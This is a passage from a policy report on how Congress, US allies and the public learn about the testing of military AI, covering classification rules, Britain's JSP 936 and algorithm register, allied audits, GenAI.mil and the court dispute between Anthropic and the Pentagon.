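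The senators asked for an independent judgement of whether the network was effective and suitable in realistic conditions. From 1 November 2024, the Director was to report twice a year "directly to the congressional defense committees", starting with a baseline that covered everything up to a large exercise in 2024. The order is stronger than the ordinary rules because it doesn't depend on the oversight list or wait for a production decision. But the senators left out survivability, so the reports need not cover whether an enemy could break into the network. The Army found that kind of fault in its NGC2 prototype. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who is the Pentagon's chief buyer, can also end the independent reports by deciding that the network is fully operational.

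The U.S. Senate committee published a few facts about the trials. The network grew from eight nodes in one 2023 exercise to 20 in the next, and the Pentagon intended a live-fire demonstration in 2024 to deliver a first version that forces could use in combat. This is more detail than the test office's list gives, and the committee evidently thought it safe to publish.

### Does access amount to oversight?

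A report helps Congress most if it arrives before the money is committed. The law ties the test office's main report to full-rate production, but Congress votes on funding every year, often long before production reaches that stage. The office finished its report on the F-35 fighter's operational testing in early 2024. According to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, the Director shared the results with Pentagon leaders and members of the defence committees, and this informed the full-rate production decision on a $2 trillion programme. By then the manufacturer had delivered hundreds of the aircraft. The report still had some effect. LegiList's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* summarises a provision in the 2025 defence act that tied F-35 numbers to certified plans for correcting the aircraft's faults.

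In August 2024 the Senate committee recommended an extra $123 million for the Joint Fires Network, in the same document that ordered the first independent assessment of the network. In May 2025 Sherman reported a House proposal to add $400 million. The second half-yearly report was due at about that time. The public can't tell whether that report had arrived, or whether anything in it supported the increase.

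Someone also has to read the report, and committee staff do much of this work. But a clearance isn't enough for the most restricted programmes, which require individual approval. A member's own defence adviser may not have that approval. The member may then have to read a technical document alone in a secure room, between votes, and leave any notes behind.

Legislators also need to know how to interpret test results. A figure of 90 per cent accuracy, for example, means little on its own. Few committee staff have tested a machine-learning model, but they can ask GAO or the test office for help. Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee that she would propose regular meetings where members and staff could go through technical details, but in March 2026 the test office still had an acting head.

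Members of Congress who know of a classified finding can do little with it in public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that the protection covered him. But each chamber can discipline its own members, and a department can become less willing to share secrets with a member who reveals them. Few senators would take those risks to disclose a system's error rate. A senator who votes against a drone because of a classified finding that it works poorly in snow therefore can't tell voters why, and may struggle to persuade colleagues who haven't read the report.

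Public facts are much easier for Congress to use. Warren and Norcross could openly warn Hegseth that cutting the test office put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025). Senators questioned Henninger about the cuts in front of reporters at her confirmation hearing (Breaking Defense, *Senators question path ahead for culled Pentagon weapons testing office*).

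Congress also lacks information that one might expect it to have. In the August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, two members of the armed services committees had to ask whether any programme had joined or left the oversight list since 2025, who makes that decision, and how often. They also asked for the testing office's study of its own workload. The list matters because access to test reports doesn't help much with a programme that the testers have stopped following.

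### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

**The strongest reason for withholding test details from the public is that enemies could exploit a known weakness.** An enemy who learns which inputs fool a recognition model can produce more of them, possibly within days, while retraining and retesting the model may take months. This clearly justifies withholding those inputs, exact error rates for weapons and sensors, and descriptions of unfixed faults, but not the number of trials or the number of faults corrected.

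Secrecy can also let a weakness go unfixed. At Henninger's confirmation hearing, Warren said that Congress created the office because the military "had been caught trying to cover up major problems", Breaking Defense reported. Her example was the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, which could burn its crew to death if a single missile hit it. Soviet gunners could have used that fact, so the case for secrecy depends both on what an enemy might learn and on whether the Army would have fixed the vehicle as quickly in secret.

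**Facts scattered across several documents can together reveal a weakness.** Suppose a public report states that a drone's recognition model met its requirement in five of six weather conditions. A contract notice lists winter images among the data to be supplied, and a budget document includes money for a retest in Alaska. None of the three mentions a fault, but someone who read them all could infer that the model has trouble with snow. The Pentagon used a version of this argument when it took down 25 years of annual reports.

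The argument is sound but has no natural limit, since almost any fact could be the missing piece. The 2009 executive order on classification sensibly lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts only if the combination reveals something that the separate facts don't. Officials would then have to name the secret that the combination reveals. They could plausibly do so for test conditions and error rates, but much less plausibly for the fact that testers ran 59 trials.

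Companies' ownership of data is a stronger reason to withhold a system's design than its test results. A developer's model design, training data and source code may be valuable trade secrets, and companies might refuse to sell to the Pentagon if it published them. Pentagon rules have also long listed test and evaluation as a reason to limit the distribution of technical documents, to avoid giving a manufacturer an unfair advantage or disadvantage. But an error rate that soldiers measured on an Army range isn't a company's invention, and a buyer's test results are supposed to affect who wins the next contract. The case for secrecy is weaker still if the company advertises its successes, as Anduril did with the Ghost X.

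**Early results can mislead.** The Army said it had fixed most of the faults described in its NGC2 memo within weeks, so a reader who saw only the memo would have had an outdated picture. This is a fair reason to delay publishing a prototype's error rates until after a retest, but not to withhold the version number and test date, which show how old the results are. It no longer applies once troops depend on the system. Companies and the services also freely publish early successes, which can mislead as badly as early failures.

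The following is a judgement about which of the eight items in a useful test report the four arguments cover. It assumes the system is a weapon or sensor, where the case for secrecy is strongest.

| Item | Known weaknesses | Combined facts | Company data | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | No | Partly | Model design and training data | No |
| Number of trials | No | Rarely | No | No |
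| Test conditions | Simulated enemy equipment | Yes | No | No |
| Error rates by type | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Until a retest |
| Performance with an operator | Reaction times | Partly | No | Until crews have trained |
| Severity of failures | What triggered them | Partly | No | Until a retest |
| Behaviour outside training conditions | The inputs that caused failure | Yes | No | Until a retest |
| Corrections and retests | Open faults | Partly | Details of the code | No |

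No argument gives much support for hiding the number of trials, yet none of the three test-office entries examined earlier included it.

### How the labels work in practice

A small group of officials has the authority to decide which types of fact are secret. They record their decisions in a classification guide for each programme, which everyone else follows. Suppose the guide for the invented Army model lists "performance against targets" as secret. A tester who writes that the model missed vehicles in snow marks the paragraph secret without making a new judgement, and so does an auditor who quotes it. One broad line in a guide can make hundreds of facts secret, some of them harmless. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment, but an outsider can rarely show that an official has done so.

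Staff don't need that authority to mark a document as controlled unclassified information. Its contents only have to fit a category on an official list, such as export-controlled technical data or a company's confidential information. Marking a whole report is easier than working out which sentences need protection.

Anyone can ask for a report under the Freedom of Information Act. The act doesn't apply to Congress, so the request has to go to the Pentagon and not to the committee that received the report. A controlled label isn't a legal ground for refusal. Officials have to rely on one of the act's nine exemptions, and four of them are especially relevant to test reports:

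- properly classified information
- information that another law protects, including technical data that companies can't export without a licence
- trade secrets and confidential commercial information
- internal advice and drafts that came before a decision

The last exemption usually protects opinions and recommendations more than the facts behind them. Officials must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A narrow request for the number of trials and the dates of testing therefore has a better chance than a request for the whole report. The legal deadline for a decision is normally 20 working days, but a sensitive request can take months or years, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

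### The October 2026 classification pilot

On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes ACME as a set of AI-aided tools for classifying and managing sensitive information. A small deployment is due within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions.

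In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for delays in releasing information, which he says erode public trust. An Air Force notice from August describes high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The Pentagon has therefore acknowledged that it keeps some information secret without good reason.

A single reference for classification rules could make it easier to publish test data. If the Pentagon decided that trial counts were unclassified for every programme, it could change the rule once and everyone would see it. However, an overly broad rule would reach every programme just as quickly. Correct classification also wouldn't require anyone to publish the AI survivability report, which may already be unclassified.

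Josh Wallin, who studies AI at CNAS, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes, but could also misclassify information faster and make it easier for an adversary to piece together declassified facts. Suppose 1 per cent of the 140 million pages are still sensitive, and a tool misses 1 per cent of those and wrongly withholds 5 per cent of the rest. It would release 14,000 sensitive pages and withhold about 7 million harmless ones.

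The Pentagon didn't immediately answer when DefenseScoop asked which AI models the pilot would use. It will have to decide what counts as a correct output. If it scores ACME on agreement with past human decisions, ACME could score very well even if it has learned to over-classify.

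## What do allied countries publish?

Allied governments publish a good deal about how they intend to test military AI but very little about the results. The United States follows a similar pattern, so American secrecy rules and the cuts to the US test office can't be the only reasons results are missing. Britain's record is the easiest to examine because its Ministry of Defence (MOD) has published both its rules on AI and a report on how its organisations are following them.

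### Britain's rule book

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to all British defence projects that include AI. It covers weapons, back-office software and language models in one document, whereas the Pentagon has a separate directive and manual.

Its testing rules are good. Testers must try the AI across its "operational design domain" (the conditions it was designed for), including the edges and realistic rare cases. They must also show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside that domain. After retraining, they must check the old behaviour as well as the new. With each model, developers must supply information that lets others judge the risk of using it, including known errors and weaknesses. A team that followed all these rules would have most of the material for a useful test report.

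Like the American directive, JSP 936 sets no numerical standard for passing. Teams must demonstrate performance to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces people or older software, a team may argue that the AI is at least as good as what it replaces. Maven would have failed this test as a replacement for the Army's analysts because it identified tanks less accurately than they did, though it might still have been useful as an assistant.

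The level of approval depends on an ethical risk rating. The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases a minister, approves projects rated "critical" or "severe". Senior defence-wide boards approve "major" ones, and individual services and agencies approve "moderate" and "minor" ones. However, teams rate the risk that would remain if safeguards worked as intended. Suppose a recognition model mislabels one object in 20, and its designers expect operators to catch nine out of ten mistakes. They would then expect one wrong label in 200 to get through. If tired operators catch only half, the figure is one in 40, but the project may already have gone to a more junior official based on the first figure.

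The evidence mostly goes to senior officials. Each major defence organisation must give the same senior civil servant a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The Ministry of Defence says senior leaders' review of risks gives assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". Parliament therefore gets the ministers' assurance, but not necessarily the test results behind it. JSP 936 calls for as much transparency as security allows, but leaves the ministry to decide how much to release. The ministry also declined to list which systems comply, saying that compliance depends on how a team builds and uses a system rather than on what the system does.

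Some of the detailed guidance isn't public either. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, isn't available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for AI ethics cards made with the ministry's laboratory. But the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, and the law firm Burges Salmon says it indicates how suppliers should design AI and provide evidence for it.

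The rules have also been hard to apply. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026) relays the abstract of a review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who found eight areas of difficulty. One was deciding whether the evidence for a system is adequate, which readers of a test report would also want to know.

### Seventeen organisations, one public report

In October 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork*, a summary of the first yearly statements. It covers 17 organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the agency that buys most equipment. Each has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that suitable rules and checks exist but does not test or certify systems.

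The ministry said its implementation of responsible AI was "at a formative stage". All the statements mentioned a shortage of qualified staff, which the ministry called the most significant challenge. Over half the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, while a minority said they weren't yet using AI. Several complained about inconsistent contract terms. These admissions are useful and resemble what GAO later found at the Pentagon.

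But the report doesn't name any AI systems or give error rates, the number of trials or the number of incidents. The ministry promised to act on "the report's recommendations" without listing any. It also judged that the level of governance in its organisations matched their level of AI activity. Readers can't check this, because the report doesn't give the number of AI projects in each organisation or the number that had been through a risk assessment.

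*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, by the ministry's own laboratory, Dstl, sets a better standard. It advises that people who find no negative evidence about a system "probably haven't looked hard enough". The ministry may well have such evidence in the files behind the 17 statements. If it published the number of systems that teams had paused, corrected or rejected, readers could see that it had looked, without learning why any particular system failed.

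### Who does the testing in Britain?

JSP 936 calls for a verification team that is separate from the model's developers and uses its own data to check the model. The US test office is also separate from the officials who buy the weapon.

In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced the ministry's newest test facility, a platform that can assess up to 100 suppliers' models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The Defence AI Centre runs the platform and is part of the National Armaments Director Group, which brings acquisition, science and support under one leadership. The ministry calls the platform "vendor-neutral". It may treat suppliers fairly, but that doesn't mean the centre is free to report results that would embarrass the organisation that wants to buy the models.

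By September 2026 the Arena was in use for a real purchase. A tender notice from the Ministry of Defence (2026) gave suppliers from 16 September to 11 October for the first stage, with a later stage planned for early 2027. The more comprehensive tests come only before deployment, so an Arena score is closer to an initial screening than to an operational test. The scores could still be useful to the public. If 40 companies' models attempt the same task on the same data, the ministry could publish how many met the requirement without naming any company or describing the images. The November announcement includes a promise of feedback to suppliers but nothing about publishing results.

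Outside testers could supply some independence. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that a desire for independent testing and skills shortages in government both contributed to demand for outside assurance. Slow procurement, a lack of funding and barriers to sharing information held the market back. An outside firm that can't see the training data has much the same problem as an American tester whose contract doesn't provide access to the model.

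In October 2025 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, was asked about placing transparency, testing and accountability requirements on private AI contracts. He answered that JSP 936 already holds purchased AI to the same standards as AI developed inside the ministry (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025)). His answer leaves open how the ministry enforces those standards over the life of a contract. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can perform well in tests and then fail six months into operational use, as data and enemy behaviour change. In April 2026 Britain also introduced a three-month fast lane for purchases, so monitoring after purchase will matter more.

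### What British auditors and Parliament have published

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, can be bluntly critical of conventional weapons programmes. In July 2025 it said the £11 billion spent so far on Britain's F-35 fighters had brought a "disappointing return", according to BBC News' *Delays and shortages in UK's F-35 jet fleet, watchdog says*. The office does not appear to have published a comparable report on a military AI system.

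The House of Commons Defence Committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* in January 2025. Computer Weekly reported that the committee found "pockets of excellence" in a ministry that still treated AI as "a novelty or a niche interest". Emma Lewell-Buck, the MP who presented the report, said it did not focus on ethics because a House of Lords committee had already examined ethics and safety in depth (Parallel Parliament, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). The Lords committee, whose inquiry into AI in weapon systems ended in December 2023, urged the government to "proceed with caution". Both inquiries were about policy and capacity, and a committee that wanted error rates would have to ask for them, as American committees would.

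Britain's nearest equivalent to a regular public verdict on weapons is a traffic-light rating of major projects. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence 2024-25* (2025) counted 47 defence projects, with 12 rated red, 27 amber and three green. In July 2026, the government's major-projects authority, NISTA (2026), covered 189 government projects, 44 of them in defence.

Unlike the US test office's four judgements, these ratings estimate whether a project will meet its objectives on time and within budget. A drone with a poor recognition model could be rated green if the contractor is delivering on schedule. The rating often comes from the official who runs the project. NISTA substitutes an independent rating only if it has reviewed or actively supported the project in the previous six months.

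The ministry's own data give more detail. One entry in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Government Major Projects Portfolio Data March 2024* (2025) covers an Army programme for finding targets and gathering battlefield intelligence, which will use automation "to speed up decision-making". The official in charge rated the programme amber, mainly because it lacked staff. The programme had spent £48.6 million of that year's £69.9 million budget. The entry explains the delays fairly well but provides none of the eight items of a useful test report. It is also out of date, since the ministry last updated the March 2024 data in January 2025.

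The way these entries handle secrets is better than their content. Where the ministry withholds a figure, it leaves a blank and names the section of the Freedom of Information Act it relies on, so readers at least know the figure exists and can challenge the reason for withholding it. For the submarine that Britain is developing with Australia and the United States, the ministry withheld the end date on national security grounds and the total cost to protect international relations. For a new frigate, it withheld the cost for commercial reasons.

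Fewer projects will get this treatment in future, because in April 2026 the government cut its central list from 189 projects to 81 and left departments to manage the others (BEC Business Cluster's *Government major projects demonstrate strong foundations for delivery* (2026)). The cut is deeper than the 2025 cut to the US oversight list, but the consequences differ because the British list never guaranteed independent testing. Pollard told Parliament in November 2025 that the ministry publishes declassified performance information for "most of our major programmes" (Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2025)). That promise will be less useful if it no longer covers the projects removed from the central list. The ministry also aims to publish more of its evaluations "where security and sensitivity rules allow" (Ministry of Defence's *MOD Evaluation Strategy to 2030*).

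### The register of government algorithms

Since 2024, British ministries have had to publish records of certain algorithms they use. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) explicitly covers the Ministry of Defence, whereas the Pentagon is exempt from the American equivalent. The government released records from the ministry and other bodies in December 2024, according to MLex's *Algo transparency reports issued by UK government departments* (2024).

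A tool needs a record if it deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. A chatbot that answers questions from would-be recruits would need one, but software that drafts internal emails would not. The rule covers pilot versions as well as finished systems.

It is harder to say whether the policy covers targeting software. The policy defines the public as any individuals, "irrespective of their nationality or geographical location". Read literally, that includes people in a foreign city whom a targeting aid might mark as combatants. The drafters probably didn't have this in mind, since their examples are about benefits, passports and medical appointments. In any case, departments needn't publish anything they could withhold under freedom of information law, which has an exemption for defence. The UK government uses that exemption in its model wording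 for a field left blank.

Still, the policy's starting point is sensible. Cases where nothing can be published are expected to be "unusual", and departments should replace sensitive details with broader descriptions where possible. They should also avoid using commercial confidentiality too freely. With the same approach, a record for the invented Army recognition model might give its purpose, supplier and test dates, with a marked blank for its performance in snow.

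### Australia

The Australian National Audit Office's *2024–25 Major Projects Report* (2025) is Australia's closest counterpart to GAO's yearly weapons assessment. It includes AIR6500, a command system for air and missile defence with an approved budget of about A$1.1 billion. Software that combines sensor data and helps commanders respond to missiles is a likely place for AI decision aids, although the report's table of results doesn't identify any.

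The auditors list three risks and one issue for AIR6500, and report 87 per cent confidence that its capability and scope will be delivered. That figure is a forecast of how much of the promised system will arrive, based on summary sheets from the defence department. It is not a test score, and the system could deliver everything in the contract and still give commanders bad advice. The table marks the schedule delay "NFP", meaning "not for publication". There is a case for this, because an enemy might learn something from the date when a missile defence system will be ready. But if officials withhold even the length of a delay, they are unlikely to volunteer the system's error rate.

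Australian testing of AI is closely tied to development. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes a trial in which government engineers worked alongside soldiers to evaluate how drone swarms behaved and to improve the drones' target recognition. AUKUS is Australia's security partnership with Britain and the United States. Engineers who fix a model as they evaluate it can learn quickly, but their findings are not equivalent to those of an independent operational test.

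Hing-Wah Kwok, an Australian defence scientist, praised being able to retrain models in the field and exchange them quickly with the United States and Britain. Retraining and exchanging models this way makes it harder to tell which country's test results apply. Suppose American engineers test version 3 of a recognition model, Australians retrain it during an exercise, and British troops receive version 4. The American results no longer describe the model the British are using. JSP 936 requires British officials to satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy, and requires new testing after an update. If the partners exchange models within hours, they will also have to finish that testing within hours or use the new version without it.

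Civilian AI policy doesn't make up for the missing military reporting. The Australian government's policy on the responsible use of AI excluded the defence portfolio when it was introduced in 2024.

### Canada, continental Europe and Israel

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has some of the strongest publication rules of any government. Before using an automated system, departments must assess its likely impact and publish the assessment. They must also test the data for bias and have outside experts review systems with greater impact. But the directive doesn't apply to national security systems, so the public doesn't get even a record with the details withheld, which would at least show that a system exists. Britain's scheme includes its defence ministry but exempts sensitive details.

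In France and Germany, the main test centres for weapons belong to the agencies that buy them, so testers have easy access to the designs but little independence from the buyers. Both countries have independent audit courts, which mainly examine spending and management. France also has a defence ethics committee, which published an opinion on autonomy in weapons in 2021. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, under certain conditions, and rejected fully autonomous ones. The opinion helps show what France will accept, but it is advice on principle and does not report how any weapon performed.

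The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across central government in a 2024 survey. Such a survey can show which organisations know what AI they are using, as GAO's reviews did for the Pentagon, but not how often a recognition model is wrong.

The most widely discussed accuracy figure for an ally's military AI came from the press. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that officers had checked a random sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

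If the report is accurate, the 90 per cent is the system's precision, and about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. A random sample of several hundred is reasonable evidence for that figure, provided the checkers could tell who was a militant. They may have relied on some of the same intelligence as the software, so the true error rate could be higher. The figure also doesn't show what happened once human officers reviewed the names. The public learned of the figure from people who weren't authorised to disclose it, as with many American failures. Israel's State Comptroller audits the armed forces, but a parliamentary subcommittee can legally keep parts of the Comptroller's reports secret for security reasons.

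### NATO's principles and its unfinished standard

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability is the most relevant to testing, but the principles leave each member to decide how to demonstrate it.

A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was supposed to make them more concrete. In February 2023 NATO announced that the board had started work on a certification standard, which it expected to finish by the end of that year. JSP 936 still described the standard as under development in November 2024. The delay is understandable, given how unsettled the methods are. On its own, a certificate would show the public only that a developer had followed a process. Readers would also need the number of trials and the test conditions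 to judge the system's performance.

The European Defence Agency, a European Union body, also published a working group's toolkits as *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. They include a ten-step process for establishing whether a system is trustworthy. The group was worried that developers test models in environments isolated from the real world, a problem that operational testing is meant to solve.

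### Legal reviews under Article 36

Most allies are bound by treaty to review whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that is studying, developing, buying or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy.

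Lawyers usually first check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon outright. They then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The answers rarely depend on much statistical evidence for a rifle, but they do for an autonomous drone. A model that reliably separates tanks from tractors in open desert may confuse them in a farming village, so a lawyer could approve it for the first setting and not the second. To do that properly, the lawyer needs error rates for each condition.

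The legal review is therefore only as good as the tests behind it. A lawyer who receives a single accuracy figure can't tell which circumstances are dangerous. Retraining is also a problem, because the new version may no longer be able to make a distinction that the approval depended on. Article 36 doesn't specify how large a change makes a weapon "new".

It also does not require states to publish their conclusions, and no state is known to do so routinely. Britain published a description of its weapon review procedures in 2016, and Australia submitted one to a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in 2018. Individual reviews have occasionally become public. In 1997, for example, a US Army legal journal printed one on a combat shotgun. Governments have good reasons to protect legal advice and weapon details, but they could still publish how many AI-enabled weapons they review each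 year and how many they approve with restrictions. Those figures would be of almost no use to an enemy.

### Does any ally publish more than the United States?

Britain's defence ministry has to contribute to a public register of algorithms, and it has published a summary of its organisations' own assurance statements on AI. The Pentagon appears to have no public counterpart to either. Both British disclosures concern how the ministry manages AI, and the register mostly leaves out weapons.

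The United States still publishes more test results than its allies, even though the old reports were removed from the open website. Britain has no test office that publicly declares a named weapon unsuitable and explains why. None of the British or Australian documents described above gives an error rate for a military AI system. It is unclear whether any public audit has examined how well a French, German or Dutch military AI system performs.

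| Country or body | Who tests | Is the tester independent of the buyer? | What is published | AI failure data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The services, with a test office overseeing listed programmes | The test office is; the services less so | Test rules, yearly test report, audits | Almost none officially; some from officials' remarks and leaks |
| Britain | Suppliers, project teams, separate verification teams and the AI Model Arena | The Arena belongs to the buying organisation | AI rule book, assurance summary, project ratings, algorithm register | None in these documents |
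| Australia | Soldiers and defence scientists | They work inside the defence department | Yearly audit of major projects, with some details withheld | None in the AIR6500 results |
| Canada | Mainly the forces and defence scientists | They work inside the defence department | Impact assessments for civilian systems; national security systems excluded | Unclear |
| France | Test centres of the procurement agency | No | Ethics opinion on autonomous weapons; audit court reports | Unclear |
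| Germany | Technical centres of the procurement office | No | Audit court reports | Unclear |
| Netherlands | Unclear for AI | Unclear | Government-wide audit survey of AI | Unclear |
| Israel | Unclear for AI | Unclear | Comptroller's reports, with parts kept secret | A disputed press report on Lavender |
| NATO | Mostly its members | Varies by member | Principles; certification standard unfinished in late 2024 | Unclear |

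## What is reported about commercial AI models in military use?

Britain's rule book for military AI covers language models, but the Pentagon's test procedures for AI exclude them. Even so, more than 1.3 million American defence personnel used the Pentagon's platform for such models within five months, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). Developers publish long accounts of how they tested the versions they sell to the public, but much less is known about the military versions. One of the most detailed public descriptions of how the Pentagon tests them comes from a lawsuit.

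### How the models reach the armed forces

The largest channel for commercial models is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). It began with Google's Gemini, for sensitive but unclassified data (Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide*). In February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join the platform, which is meant for 3 million civilian and military staff (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026)).

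In those five months, users reportedly wrote tens of millions of prompts and built hundreds of thousands of AI agents. The usage figures do not include an error rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how many answers were wrong. If users sent 20 million prompts, for example, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 200,000 wrong answers.

Other models run on classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and added Oracle later that day. Officials said the models would help staff combine data, follow events and make decisions.

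The military also gets commercial models through contractors' products. Federal News Network reported that the Pentagon plans to put AI agents into command-and-control systems such as the Maven Smart System. A buyer who tests such a product may not know which model and version it uses, or when the contractor last changed them.

### Why weapons-testing rules fit poorly

A weapons tester starts from a mission, but a language model on GenAI.mil has about as many missions as it has users. A clerk may ask it to summarise the rules on leave while an officer asks it to compare two plans of attack. An average score over both tasks would be of little use to either.

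The tester also has to decide what counts as the system, a problem with no real equivalent in an operational test of a missile. The model's answers depend on an administrator's instructions, the documents it can search and the tools it can use. An administrator can change any of these in an afternoon without changing the model's version number.

The existing rules don't cover any of this. The tests required for subscription services needn't measure how often a model gives wrong answers, and the directive on autonomous weapons applies only to weapons. An AI agent that drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve could fall outside both.

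### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole department, published under the administration's preferred name for it, Department of War (2026). It orders the CDAO to get new models to troops within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must eliminate where they slow fielding. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI is policy, not law, so the board could probably waive that too.

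Hegseth's stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He may be right about some uses. A model that drafts routine emails can be useful despite occasional mistakes, and a six-month test would leave staff with an outdated version. But the strategy applies the same 30 days to those uses and to battle planning.

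The strategy also changed what the department means by responsible AI. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. GAO also interprets the strategy as clarifying what responsible AI requires.

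Defense One (2026) went further and counted responsible AI itself among the blockers, which the text does not do. The text makes a more specific change by adding a contract term to the definition. But a contract can settle only what the customer may try, and a model may be unreliable even when the use is lawful.

The strategy calls for a lot of measurement, mostly of speed, use and effect on missions. It clearly orders only one test of the models' answers, a benchmark for "model objectivity", due within 90 days, to screen out what Hegseth called ideological tuning. The strategy sets no error rate and doesn't call for anyone to publish results.

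### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the fullest public account of the company's break with the Pentagon.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave it three days to drop those as well. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a legal label Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries.

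The Pentagon argues that an elected government decides how its forces fight and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said its leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. Thayer (2026), writing for a policy group close to the administration's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. This is a serious argument, because a commander can't base a plan on a tool that may refuse the task.

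Amodei replied that the two limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". He told officials that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave the court evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

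The courts have split. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

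The two rulings conflict less about the technology than they seem to. Anthropic can't alter a model the Pentagon already runs, but it designs the next one.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that forbade defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

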